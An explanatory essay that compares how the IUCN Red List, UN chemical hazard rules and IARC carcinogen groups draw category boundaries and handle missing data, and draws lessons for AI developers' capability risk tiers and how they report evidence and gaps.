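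IUCN requires assessors to measure the area a species occupies by counting occupied squares of 2 × 2 km. A species falls below the Critically Endangered threshold of 10 km² only if it occupies at most two squares, or 8 km². If the squares were 3.2 km wide, a single one would cover 10.24 km², and no species could qualify as Critically Endangered on this measure. Assessors are also not allowed to use a finer map, even if it describes the habitat more accurately, because the thresholds are meant for the 2 km grid. A finer map shrinks the measured area and would put more species in the higher categories than the definitions intend.

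Professional researchers have applied the wrong range threshold. A 2017 commentary in Mongabay describes how Ramesh and colleagues used eBird, a database of sightings from birdwatchers, to recalculate the ranges of 18 birds in India's Western Ghats mountains. They concluded that the Red List might be underestimating the threat to ten of them. One was the black-and-orange flycatcher, for which they found 9,300 km² of suitable habitat. They compared this with the 20,000 km² threshold for extent of occurrence and argued for moving the bird up to Vulnerable. But suitable habitat is at most an area of occupancy, for which the threshold is 2,000 km², so the flycatcher didn't qualify. With the right threshold, only two of the 18 birds were candidates for a higher category, and they would still have had to meet the further conditions.

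Extent of occurrence and area of occupancy are easy to confuse because both describe where a species lives in square kilometres, but they matter for different reasons. Extent of occurrence shows how widely the risk to a species is spread, because a fire or a disease is less likely to reach every part of a large region. Two desert species could have the same extent of occurrence even if one lives throughout the desert and the other only at its oases. The oasis species would have a much smaller area of occupancy, and losing a few oases could be a disaster for it.

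The rules also set a minimum quality of evidence for each criterion. For criterion A, an assessor may use a suspected fall in numbers, based for instance on worsening habitat. For C and D, the population size has to be at least an estimate calculated from data such as sample counts. If the evidence is weaker, the species doesn't meet the criterion, even if the number meets the threshold.

Some researchers respond to these restrictions by designing their own criteria. In *Clarifying misconceptions of extinction risk assessment with the IUCN Red List*, Collen, Dulvy and colleagues consider the misconceptions that lead to such adapted versions the most consequential. Adapted criteria might well suit beetles or corals better, but a beetle and a whale can't be compared if they are rated Endangered under different rules.

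### One set of thresholds for mayflies and whales

A mayfly population and a whale population can both halve in ten years, but the whales will need much longer to recover. The Red List therefore applies the same percentage thresholds to every species but measures the decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. Generation length is the average age of the parents of newborn individuals. For a mayfly it might be one year, so assessors use the ten-year minimum, while for a whale it might be 25 years, so they use 75.

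The difference this makes can be large. In one of IUCN's worked examples, a species with a generation length of 20 years falls from 20,000 mature individuals in 1961 to 14,000 in 1981. If it loses the same proportion every year, its decline over three generations is:

1 − (14,000 ÷ 20,000)^(60 ÷ 20) = 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

That makes the species Endangered under criterion A. Over ten years, the same rate of loss gives a decline of about 16%, which is too small for the species to count as threatened under this criterion. Akçakaya and colleagues reject a recent proposal to use one fixed period for every species because it would understate the risk to long-lived ones.

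Because the period is long, a species can also meet criterion A while its numbers are growing, if they are still far enough below their level three generations ago.

Other definitions also vary with the species' biology, while the thresholds stay the same. If 100 males and 500 females of a strictly monogamous species are able to breed, an assessor might count only 200 mature individuals.

The Red List measures a species' decline over a period based on its generation length, which is the average age of parents. Hunters often kill the older animals, which lowers that average. If assessors used the shorter generation length, they would measure the decline over a shorter period and find a smaller decline. The species might then move to a lower category, which could lead to more hunting. To prevent this, IUCN requires assessors to use the generation length from before the disturbance.

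OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 gives similar protection. If a developer compared each new model with the latest tools, every release could look like a small step, even if the total increase in help since 2021 were large.

### Do the criteria pick out the right species?

Waiting to see which species die out is a poor test of the Red List's categories, because listing a species may prompt people to protect it. Even without protection, survival would prove little. A species at the Vulnerable threshold for criterion E has a 10% chance of extinction in 100 years, so nine in ten such species should survive the century. AI tiers have the same problem. If a developer puts a model in a high tier and adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

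Researchers get around this by using species that nobody can rescue, because they exist only in a computer or are already extinct.

In the computer version, researchers simulate a population year by year under some threat. Early in the simulation, they assign a Red List category using what an assessor could have known at that point, such as the population's size and recent decline. Then they continue the simulation to see whether the species dies out. Akçakaya and colleagues cite two such studies of climate change, in which the criteria identified species as threatened long before they went extinct.

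Newer simulations are less favorable to the Red List criteria. *Red List criteria underestimate climate-related extinction risk of range-shifting species*, a 2025 preprint, tested IUCN's guidance for assessing climate threats on virtual species with varied life histories. Models of suitable habitat gave adequate warning for species whose ranges were only contracting, but consistently underestimated the risk for species whose ranges were moving. The guidance assumes that a population falls in proportion to its habitat, which did not happen in the simulations. Models that calculated a probability of extinction, as criterion E requires, gave late warnings for every kind of species, especially the most threatened.

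The result for criterion E casts some doubt on the view that a calculated probability is the real answer and the other criteria are rough substitutes. It also supports listing the imaginary frog as Endangered, even though its calculated probability of extinction is only 6%.

The passenger pigeon is the best-known extinct species used to test the criteria. North America may have had 5 billion of these birds in the early 1800s, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, reconstructed the decline with models of hunting, habitat loss and disturbance at nests, then applied the modern criteria to the results. The criteria would have classed the pigeon as threatened long before it vanished from the wild. GBIF, an international database of species records that supplied some of the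 data, attributes the extinction mainly to decades of commercial hunting.

The pigeon also shows why it helps to have several criteria. A bird that numbers in the billions can't meet the population limits in criteria C or D until it is nearly gone, so an early warning would most likely have had to come from criterion A, which measures the rate of decline.

Testing the criteria on one extinct species can show whether they would have identified a real danger, but not how often they classify safe species as threatened. A rule that listed every bird in America as threatened would also have passed the pigeon test. An earlier study by Keith and colleagues is more useful here because it paired extinct species with surviving relatives, which tested for both kinds of error. The criteria generally put the survivors in lower categories.

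Akçakaya and colleagues conclude that the Red List criteria have more scientific support than any other method of classifying extinction risk. Nine of them were on the working group that revised the criteria before 2001, so they are partly judging their own work. But they can cite tests with known outcomes, which no AI developer can do for its tiers.

### The rule for model tiers, and the problem of false alarms

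The Red List suggests that an AI risk tier should have several independent criteria, that the highest result should decide the tier, and that each threshold should come with a specified test protocol.

For biological weapons, a developer might set one threshold for how much a model helps novices in a laboratory trial, another for how well it corrects failed experiments, and a third for how much of a procedure it can complete by itself using laboratory equipment. A model that crossed any of these thresholds would go into the higher tier, even if it fell well below the other two. Currently, OpenAI's advisory group can weigh a worrying score against reassuring evidence, which allows something close to averaging.

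The protocol would standardize measurement, as the 2 km grid does. Suppose a model completes a task in 20% of attempts. If testers give it ten independent attempts and count any success, its expected score is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The same model would fall below a 50% threshold with one attempt and above it with ten, so the threshold is meaningless unless the protocol fixes the number of attempts. The protocol would also need to fix the model's tools, the participants' training and what the control group may use.

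The strongest objection to a rule like this is that it raises false alarms. If a model below the true danger level has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests by bad luck, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With ten tests it is 40%. IUCN gives this effect as one possible reason why species qualify under A to D more often than under E. The evidence on whether A to D are too cautious is mixed. Some studies find them more cautious than E, while others find that they may not be very cautious when data are scarce.

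False alarms can do harm even on a list with no legal force. Ramesh and colleagues argued that too much protection for some birds was better than too little. The Mongabay commentary replied that conservation money is scarce, so exaggerating the threat to one species can take resources from another that needs them more, and that false alarms damage the credibility of the whole effort. For AI, a false alarm could delay a release or lead to months of unnecessary security work, and developers would fight much harder to avoid it. They would also have a reason to run fewer tests, because under this rule an extra test can raise a model's tier but never lower it. Red List assessors can't skip criteria in this way, because IUCN wrote them and assessors must apply every one that the data allow.

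The 23% figure is probably too high for real models, because scores on tests of related skills tend to rise and fall together. Where false alarms remain a problem, it is better to make each criterion stricter, as IUCN did when it required further conditions alongside a small range. With five independent tests, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% to keep the overall rate near 5%. A developer could achieve this by running larger trials, which cost more, or by setting higher thresholds, which would miss more of the dangerous models.

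## How do chemical rules draw category boundaries?

The categories for acute toxicity are based on potency, meaning how small a dose does harm, while those for carcinogens are based on the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer. A chemical in Category 1 for acute toxicity can therefore kill in tiny amounts, but a chemical in Category 1 for cancer may be only a weak cause of it.

### Lethal doses

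The acute toxicity boundaries are based on the LD50, the single dose expected to kill half of a group of test animals. Toxicologists express it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and prefer to test swallowed chemicals on rats. Many chemicals have no LD50, so the rules use the acute toxicity estimate (ATE), which is the LD50 where one exists and otherwise a figure derived from other data. A lower ATE means a more toxic chemical.

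The United Nations sets these categories for swallowed chemicals:

| Category | ATE (mg/kg) | Upper limit for a 70 kg person | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | 0.35 g | Skull and crossbones, "Fatal if swallowed" |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | 3.5 g | Skull and crossbones, "Fatal if swallowed" |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | 21 g | Skull and crossbones, "Toxic if swallowed" |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | 140 g | Exclamation mark, "Harmful if swallowed" |
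| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 350 g | No symbol, "May be harmful if swallowed" |

The third column just multiplies the threshold by 70, but people can be more or less sensitive than rats. Methanol is much more poisonous to people than to rats, and its rat LD50 alone would put it in a milder category than Category 3, where EU law places it.

Categories 2 to 4 are wide, with upper limits six to ten times their lower limits. If one laboratory measures an LD50 of 120 and another measures 180, the chemical is in Category 3 either way. A disagreement of that size can change the category only near a boundary.

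Swallowing, skin contact and inhalation each have their own thresholds. *Classifying mixtures in the GHS*, a set of training slides from the United Nations institute UNITAR, includes an exercise about an imaginary product with an LD50 of 6,500 mg/kg by mouth and 150 mg/kg through the skin. The product has no category for swallowing but is in Category 2 for skin contact.

### Known, presumed and suspected carcinogens

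The GHS classifies carcinogens by the strength of the evidence and sets no dose thresholds for them. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in people, largely on human evidence, and Category 1B is for substances presumed to do so, largely on animal evidence. Labels for both carry "Danger" and "May cause cancer". Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, where the evidence is less convincing, and its labels carry "Warning" and "Suspected of causing cancer".

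The United Nations acknowledges that carcinogens vary greatly in potency and that it may be important to account for this. But the 2023 edition of its chemical classification rules said that methods for estimating potency still had to be developed.

The best-known carcinogen list comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. OSHA says American chemical makers may rely on an IARC listing instead of applying the carcinogen criteria themselves. IARC also classifies things that the GHS doesn't cover, such as occupations and foods.

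IARC's *Preamble* (2019) sets out its procedures. A group of experts grades three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in animals, and research on how the agent might cause cancer. The experts then combine the grades roughly as follows.

| Group | Meaning | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
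| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Everything else, often because of gaps in the research |

Evidence in people is "sufficient" when the experts have established a causal link and are reasonably confident that chance and bias don't explain the results. It is "limited" when a causal link is credible but they can't rule out chance or bias. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, and "strong" mechanistic evidence doesn't imply a potent carcinogen.

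### Strong evidence of a small effect

In October 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoking, and red meat in Group 2A. The announcement came from 22 experts from 10 countries, and the Union for International Cancer Control republished it as *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015).

IARC's groups reflect how certain scientists are that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* explains. The evidence on processed meat is convincing, and WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) states that eating it causes colorectal cancer. But the effect is fairly small. IARC's experts estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk by about 18%. If 50 people in 1,000 would otherwise get the disease, 59 would get it at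 that higher risk. Smoking, by comparison, multiplies the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold.

A weak carcinogen can reach Group 1 because the strength of the evidence depends partly on how easy the substance is to study. Millions of people eat bacon, so researchers can follow very large groups for decades and detect a small increase in cancer risk. An industrial chemical that gave most exposed rats tumours would probably go in Group 2B if only a few hundred workers had ever handled it and nobody had studied them or the mechanism. It might still be far more potent than bacon.

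IARC has decent reasons to identify hazards even where the risk looks low. Many people may have a little exposure, and nobody knows how much exposure many populations have. Governments can then estimate the risk and decide what to do. But the public usually hears which group IARC chose before it hears an estimate of the risk.

### How people read the groups

In 2011 IARC put radiation from mobile phones in Group 2B. In an online survey about the announcement, participants mostly misunderstood both how likely phones were to cause cancer and how large the increase in risk might be, and they greatly overestimated the possible risk.

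Newspapers could make the same classification sound frightening or trivial by choosing different comparisons. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about risk and statistics, noted that phones sounded dangerous when compared with exhaust fumes and the pesticide DDT, but harmless when compared with coffee and talcum powder. Both comparisons accurately described the evidence, but neither showed how large the risk was. The chemistry website Compound Interest (2023) mentions a harsher criticism, that the system is "more frequently misleading than helpful", at least as the media often report it.

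People also seem to treat weak evidence as confirmation. *Mind the uncertainties* (Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,520 Swedish adults about twelve factors whose link to cancer is unproven. About 63% thought food additives increase the risk of cancer, and about half thought the same of stress and of burnt food. University graduates were more likely than others to believe this about stress and burnt food, so general education may not help much. However, the questions didn't cover IARC's groups, and the only possible answers were "yes", "no" and "do not know", so someone who suspected a tiny risk and someone who feared a large one would both have answered yes.

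### Which evidence counts

The Red List requires assessors to measure area of occupancy on one specified grid. For health and environmental hazards, the GHS instead accepts any test that scientists have shown to be reliable and relevant for its purpose. This lets companies use results they already have, which saves money and laboratory animals. For physical hazards such as flammability, however, the GHS specifies the test methods.

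Different tests can support the same category because each has its own threshold. Several tests for skin corrosion apply a chemical to lab-grown human skin tissue and measure how much of it survives. For the most corrosive subcategory, survival after three minutes must be below 35%, 25%, 18% or 15%, depending on the test. AI developers could similarly keep their own tests, as long as someone worked out which score on each test corresponds to the same tier.

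Some categories follow directly from test results. For others, including the carcinogen categories, the classifier must judge the weight of evidence from all the relevant studies together, both positive and negative. Good human data generally count for more than animal data. Experts can disagree in these judgments, as they have over the weedkiller glyphosate.

Positive and negative results don't count equally. A single well-conducted positive study may be enough to classify a chemical if the result is statistically and biologically significant. A negative human study doesn't necessarily cancel a positive animal study, because the human study may have been too small to detect a rare effect. If a chemical gives one in every 100 exposed workers a tumour that nobody else gets, a study of 100 exposed workers would still find no cases about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For carcinogens, the United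 Nations generally requires more complete information to lower the level of concern than to raise it.

The classifier should not label a chemical a carcinogen if good evidence shows that it causes tumours in rats by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people.

### Mixtures

Most products are mixtures, and there are far too many to test them all. For most health hazards, a supplier uses test results for the whole mixture if it has them. Otherwise it can use results for a very similar mixture. In one of UNITAR's examples, lemon-scented bleach can take the classification of the strawberry-scented version if the fragrances are equally irritating and equally concentrated. If there is no similar mixture, the supplier classifies the product based on its ingredients.

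Chemical rules classify mixtures that contain carcinogens by concentration. A mixture that contains at least 0.1% of a Category 1 carcinogen is also in Category 1. A mixture that contains a Category 2 carcinogen normally needs a warning label at 1% or more. Between 0.1% and 1%, the safety data sheet must mention the ingredient, but authorities differ on whether to require a label.

Cut-offs are easy to apply but crude. The carcinogen categories don't measure potency, so 0.1% of a weak carcinogen has the same effect on the label as 0.1% of a powerful one. The cut-off also applies to each ingredient separately. Three Category 1 carcinogens at 0.09% each come to 0.27% of a mixture, but none of them reaches the cut-off. The supplier must still classify the mixture if it knows of a hazard at those concentrations. (Cut-offs can also tempt suppliers to dilute.)

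Acute toxicity has a potency figure for each ingredient, which allows a better method. The supplier combines the figures with the additivity formula, where C is each ingredient's percentage of the mixture:

100 ÷ ATE(mixture) = C₁ ÷ ATE₁ + C₂ ÷ ATE₂ + …

The formula adds up lethal doses. If an animal swallows 100 mg of the mixture per kilogram of body weight, it swallows C₁ mg/kg of the first ingredient. Dividing this by the ingredient's ATE gives the fraction of a lethal dose that the ingredient contributes. The sum of these fractions across all ingredients is the number of lethal doses in 100 mg/kg of the mixture.

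Suppose a cleaning product contains 20% of an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg, and the other 80% is water. Water isn't acutely toxic, so the supplier leaves it out:

100 ÷ ATE(mixture) = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2

ATE(mixture) = 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 mg/kg

The pure ingredient is in Category 3, but the product is in Category 4 because an animal would have to swallow five times as much of the product to get the same dose. The product's label therefore has an exclamation mark instead of a skull and crossbones.

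UNITAR gives a harder example with four ingredients:

| Ingredient | Share of mixture | Oral ATE (mg/kg) | Share ÷ ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 150 | 0.200 |
| B | 5.5% | 225 | 0.024 |
| C | 3.5% | 30 | 0.117 |
| D | 61% | Over 5,000 | Left out |

The last column adds up to 0.341, so the mixture's ATE is 100 ÷ 0.341 = 293 mg/kg, just inside Category 3. Ingredient C makes up only 3.5% of the mixture but accounts for about a third of its toxicity. An ordinary weighted average of the four ATEs would be over 3,100 mg/kg, which is outside Categories 1 to 4. Averaging would obscure the toxicity because most of the product is harmless, much as averaging the Red List criteria would obscure the one that indicates the greatest risk to a species.

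The European rules, reproduced in REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic*, use the same formula. Suppliers normally count only ingredients that make up at least 1% of the mixture, and a separate correction covers untested ingredients. If a supplier knows an ingredient's category but not its ATE, it uses a cautious substitute value. For Category 3, which runs from 50 to 300, that value is 100.

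The formula assumes that the ingredients don't make each other more or less toxic. Whoever classifies a mixture must consider any available information that its ingredients make each other more toxic, and needs enough data to move it to a milder category on the grounds that they counteract each other.

### Leaving out a class without redefining it

Sectors, like countries, can leave out some hazard classes or categories. The UN's model rules for transporting dangerous goods cover oral toxicity only up to 300 mg/kg, so the cleaning product with an ATE of 500 could need a warning label in a shop but no toxicity symbol for transport. Transport rules have also not covered long-term effects such as cancer, because of the kinds of exposure expected in transport.

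Authorities also have some freedom over detail. They may merge carcinogen Categories 1A and 1B but must keep the original numbering. Because the cut-offs are fixed, Category 3 for oral toxicity means the same thing wherever it is used.

AI developers also cover different areas. This would be much less of a problem if they defined the areas they share in the same way, but OpenAI and Anthropic define the biological weapons area differently.

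### Two scales for AI models

The problem with the carcinogen categories suggests that developers should use separate scales to report how severe a model's capability is and how strong the evidence for it is.

A trial can produce any combination of effect size and strength of evidence, so a single scale can't describe both properly. If five of ten novices complete a laboratory protocol with a model's help and two of ten complete it without, the gain is 30 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. In a trial with 5,000 people in each group, success rates of 23% with the model and 20% without would be strong evidence of a small gain.

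Current AI tiers largely merge a model's capability with the developer's certainty about it. They are defined only by capability, but the decision to put a model in a tier also depends on how sure the developer is. Level 3 for Claude Opus 4 was a precaution, whereas Critical for Astra was a finding, but the tier names don't show this difference. Developers discuss their evidence in the reports they publish with their models, but they have no common scale for rating it.

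A simple evidence scale might have three grades: "shown" for a direct demonstration or a good trial with people, "indicated" for results from easier tests, and "not ruled out". Claude Opus 4 would have been "Level 3, not ruled out" at release. Outsiders would then know that the most useful next step was better testing, and would be less likely to take the tier as proof that the model was dangerous. If later tests ruled out the risk, Anthropic could lower the tier without seeming to weaken its standards.

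The main objection to a separate evidence grade is that it would give developers an excuse to put off expensive safeguards. A company could accept that a capability would be catastrophic but grade the evidence as weak. It would also have a reason not to run a trial that might strengthen the evidence. Chemical labels set an awkward precedent, since a suspected carcinogen gets a milder warning than a known one, regardless of potency.

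Developers could avoid this by basing safeguards on severity alone, even when the evidence grade is only "not ruled out". A company would then gain nothing by avoiding a trial, because it would need good evidence to drop the safeguards. But this would also cause more false alarms. As models improve, developers will find it harder to rule anything out, and a tier that includes nearly every new model no longer helps anyone decide which ones need the most protection. The lowest evidence grade would therefore need its own threshold, such as a set score on an easier test.

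## What happens when there are no data?

A model that was tested and found to lack a dangerous ability can look the same to outsiders as a model that nobody tested, because neither carries a warning. The Red List has separate categories for species found to be at low risk and species that nobody has assessed. Chemical rules make a similar distinction on some labels, but AI developers have no common way to make it.

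### Safe, unclear or never examined

A frog that is not listed as threatened might be Least Concern because assessors found it was far from meeting the criteria, Data Deficient because they had too little information to judge its extinction risk even indirectly, or Not Evaluated because nobody has assessed it. IUCN tells readers not to treat Data Deficient or Not Evaluated species as if they were safe.

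Most species are Not Evaluated. When the Red List held 112,432 species, assessors had evaluated only 8% of described species, and 15% of the listed species were Data Deficient, according to *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring*.

Assessors can list a species as Data Deficient only after considering all five criteria and explaining in writing why each one is unusable. If they have considered only some of them, the species stays Not Evaluated. The data must also be so poor that both Critically Endangered and Least Concern are plausible. An assessor who can rule out Least Concern has to choose another category, even if several remain possible.

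IUCN acknowledges that assessors may feel strongly inclined to classify a species as Data Deficient. It discourages this because species in that category are less obvious targets for conservation, however great their needs.

One of IUCN's imaginary examples is a hummingbird known from a single skin bought in Bogotá in the 1900s. The bird may have come from the mountains nearby, but some skins sold in Bogotá came from as far away as Ecuador. Without a location, an assessor can't measure its range or find out what threatens it, so it is Data Deficient. A beetle known from one specimen would be different if the label named the forest and loggers had since cleared half of it. Even without a population count, one occupied grid square, one location and a shrinking habitat could be enough for Critically Endangered under criterion B.

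A species can be well studied and still lack the data needed to assess its extinction risk. Biologists may know in detail what it eats and how it breeds but have no idea how many there are.

### How good the evidence must be

Assessors can avoid Data Deficient so often because the criteria accept some fairly weak evidence. IUCN sorts evidence into five grades:

| Grade | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
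| Observed | Well-documented direct observation | A census of all known adults |
| Estimated | A calculation from data, with stated assumptions | Counts of singing males on sample routes, scaled up to the whole population |
| Projected | An estimate extended into the future or to other places | A measured decline, continued for another ten years |
| Inferred | An indirect measure in the same general kind of unit | A fall in fish numbers, judged from smaller catches |
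| Suspected | A measure in a different kind of unit, or circumstantial evidence | A fall in numbers, judged from the amount of habitat lost |

Observed, estimated and projected figures are interchangeable under the criteria, and the distinction matters only for record-keeping. Inferred and suspected figures are weaker because they need more assumptions. For example, a smaller catch may mean there are fewer fish, or only that fewer boats went out. If the assessor also has good records of how much fishing took place and where, the same catch figures can support an estimate.

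Assessors can use suspected evidence for criterion A. Criterion B requires an estimated range, C and D an estimated population, and E an estimated probability of extinction. Assessors can infer the continuing decline that often accompanies the range requirement in B. For C, they must estimate the decline if they rely on its rate, but can infer it if they rely on one of the other risk factors.

If an assessor can only infer that 200 adults remain, for example, the species doesn't qualify as Endangered under criterion D, even though the threshold is 250. It may still qualify under criterion A if its habitat has shrunk enough to suggest a large decline. Some poorly studied species therefore qualify under A but not under the criteria that require stronger evidence.

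An AI developer could similarly publish what kind of evidence each threshold requires. A reader of a frontier safety framework usually can't tell whether a good score on a written test is enough to put a model in a higher tier, or whether the developer would wait for a trial with people.

### Are Data Deficient species safe?

Many people count Data Deficient species as if none were threatened. The usual figure for the whole Red List, 28% threatened, is the number of threatened species divided by the number of all assessed species, including the Data Deficient ones.

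*One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* gives three figures instead, based on different assumptions about the missing species. Suppose assessors have examined 1,000 species, of which 200 are threatened, 150 are Data Deficient and none are extinct:

- If no Data Deficient species is threatened, the share is 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%.
- If they are threatened at the same rate as the others, it is 200 ÷ 850 = 23.5%.
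- If all of them are threatened, it is 350 ÷ 1,000 = 35%.

The paper treats the middle figure as the best estimate. But species with little data may differ from the others, and there is some evidence that they are in more danger.

In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) trained and tested a machine-learning model on 28,363 species whose categories were known. The model predicted whether a species was threatened using information such as its taxonomic group, its range size, and the climate and human pressures within its range. They chose these inputs from more than 400 candidates. They then applied the model to 7,699 Data Deficient species for which IUCN had range maps.

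The model predicted that 56% of the species without enough data were threatened, compared with 28% of the species with enough data. For amphibians without enough data, the figure was 85%.

Borgelt and colleagues had set aside a quarter of the known species to test the model, and it classified about 85% of them correctly. It was right more than 90% of the time when it predicted that a species was not threatened, but only 60% to 67% of the time when it predicted that a species was threatened.

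A Red List update after the training gave a better test of whether the 56% is far too high. In it, assessors placed 123 formerly Data Deficient species on the risk scale. The model had been right about 94 of them, or 76%. Its mistakes almost cancelled out, so it had labelled 63 species as threatened and assessors listed 62. A conservationist who relied on the model for a single species would be wrong about a quarter of the time, but its estimate of the overall share of threatened species was nearly perfect.

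That is encouraging, but 123 species is a small sample and probably not a random one. Assessors can reclassify a species only when they have enough information, and people may look harder for information about the species that worry them.

The 85% figure for amphibians looks less reliable. Between 2004 and 2020, assessors moved 656 amphibian species out of Data Deficient. They listed 52% of these as threatened, compared with about 40% of amphibians that had never been Data Deficient. The species that are still Data Deficient could be worse off than those 656, but a jump from 52% to 85% would be surprising. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* makes the more modest assumption that Data Deficient amphibians are threatened at least as often as the average of 40.7%.

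Predictions for other groups vary too. An earlier model classed 19% of 292 Data Deficient land reptiles as threatened, whereas Borgelt and colleagues predicted 59% for a larger group that included sea and freshwater reptiles. *Effectiveness of South Africa's network of protected areas* predicted that 32% of the Data Deficient plants it examined were threatened. It suggests that many unassessed species live in remote places, which are hard for botanists to reach but are also less disturbed by human activity.

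So Data Deficient animals are probably in more danger than the average assessed species, but how much more is not well known. In *The unknown extinction risk of understudied species*, Borgelt's team says its predictions should not replace expert assessments. The predictions are more useful for deciding which species experts should look at first. Akçakaya and colleagues report that the share of Data Deficient species on the list has fallen for a decade, probably because of better data and clearer guidance.

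The Red List's experience is a warning for anyone designing a similar label. IUCN has repeatedly explained that Data Deficient doesn't mean safe, yet Borgelt and colleagues found that conservation studies generally ignore these species and sometimes treat them as not threatened. The label imposes no duties, so users face no consequences for overlooking it.

### Chemicals with missing data

American suppliers don't have to test their chemicals, so they often need to fill gaps in the data. For acute toxicity, OSHA lets them estimate it from data on closely related substances, a different route of exposure, human poisonings or other toxicity tests. Making these estimates takes a highly trained expert.

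Read-across means estimating a substance's hazards from data on a similar one. OSHA's rules on skin damage require reliable test data on the similar substance and a justification of the similarity. A computer model's prediction of toxicity from a molecule's structure generally counts for less than well-justified read-across.

Under the skin rules, suppliers also can't leave a chemical unclassified just because a computer model finds no worrying feature in the molecule. A lack of reported accidents isn't sufficient evidence either, because usually nobody knows how many people came into contact with the chemical. AI developers should be equally careful about arguing that a model is safe because nobody has reported a catastrophe.

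When there is no other information, a simple measurement sometimes determines the classification. For example, a supplier with only a pH reading must treat a substance as corrosive to skin if its pH is 2 or below, or 11.5 or above. The substance stays in the most severe category for skin damage until better data show that it doesn't belong there.

If an ingredient of unknown acute toxicity makes up at least 1% of an untested mixture and the supplier can't estimate its toxicity, the label and safety data sheet must state what percentage of the mixture has unknown toxicity. European law requires the same (REACH Online).

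The supplier then classifies the mixture from its known ingredients. If the unknown ingredients make up 10% or less, the supplier uses the ordinary additivity formula, which leaves them out and so treats them as harmless. Above 10%, the supplier replaces the 100 in that formula with the percentage that is known:

(100 − unknown %) ÷ ATE(mixture) = C₁ ÷ ATE₁ + C₂ ÷ ATE₂ + …

Suppose a cleaning product contains 20% of an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg, 50% of an untested ingredient and 30% water. Without the correction:

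100 ÷ ATE(mixture) = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, so ATE(mixture) = 500 mg/kg

With the correction:

(100 − 50) ÷ ATE(mixture) = 0.2, so ATE(mixture) = 250 mg/kg

The correction moves the product from Category 4 to Category 3, and its label gets a skull and crossbones instead of an exclamation mark.

The correction assumes that the unknown part is no worse than the rest, so it is less cautious than it sounds. The known half of the product has an ATE of 250, and the formula assigns the same figure to the unknown half. If the untested ingredient had an ATE of 5, the product's true ATE would be about 10, well inside Category 2. The label would carry the right symbol but the words "Toxic if swallowed" instead of "Fatal if swallowed".

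The 10% allowance can hide a bigger error. If the same product contained 10% of the untested ingredient and 70% water, the supplier would make no correction and would put it in Category 4. With an ATE of 5 for the untested ingredient, the true figure would be:

100 ÷ (20 ÷ 100 + 10 ÷ 5) = 45 mg/kg

That is Category 2. The buyer's only clue would be the statement that 10% of the product is of unknown toxicity.

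### Requiring data before sale

The European Union is stricter than the United States. Under REACH, a company above the one-tonne threshold must supply safety data on a substance before selling it. The required data increase with tonnage, so a company that sells thousands of tonnes must supply many more studies than one that sells two.

REACH has produced a lot of data, but companies have often left out important parts. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks a selection of registration files. In 2016, about 91% of the files it evaluated lacked crucial information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2018, it asked for more information about 211 of 286 registrations (74%), according to the Food Packaging Forum. In 2024, it made 313 checks covering almost 2,000 registrations and sent 208 decisions requesting more data, according to the National Law Review.

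These figures show that a legal duty to supply data doesn't guarantee that the data arrive. They don't show how complete the average file is, because ECHA concentrates on files that may have gaps. They also can't show a clear trend, since a single check can now cover many registrations.

Checking seems to help. ECHA slides in *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH*, published by BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, report that 1,235 of 1,442 completed evaluations (86%) ended with compliant information. The number of files is the harder problem. ECHA had checked 23.5% of them by the end of 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*.

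According to a European Commission summary, a recent five-year review found that the files had improved but many substances still awaited full evaluation. The European Outdoor Group, an industry association, also noted incomplete data and late updates.

A new system can take years to fill with data. Britain set up its own version of REACH after leaving the EU. Most of the files companies had submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data, because transitional rules allowed them to supply it later, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*.

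### How AI developers report gaps

AI developers publish test results in system cards and model cards, where they can be candid about gaps, but readers have to search for those gaps.

Anthropic's Level 3, for example, covers CBRN weapons as a group, but the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 explains that Anthropic didn't run its own tests for chemical weapons because it was prioritizing biological ones. A US government agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic doesn't publish those results. The detailed public evidence therefore concerned only biological weapons, which someone who saw only the tier couldn't have known.

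OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists nuclear and radiological risks as a research category with no High or Critical threshold, and harmful manipulation has no tiers yet either. OpenAI can test a model in these areas but has no tier to assign it. A reader who finds no warning in a system card could easily take that as a good result.

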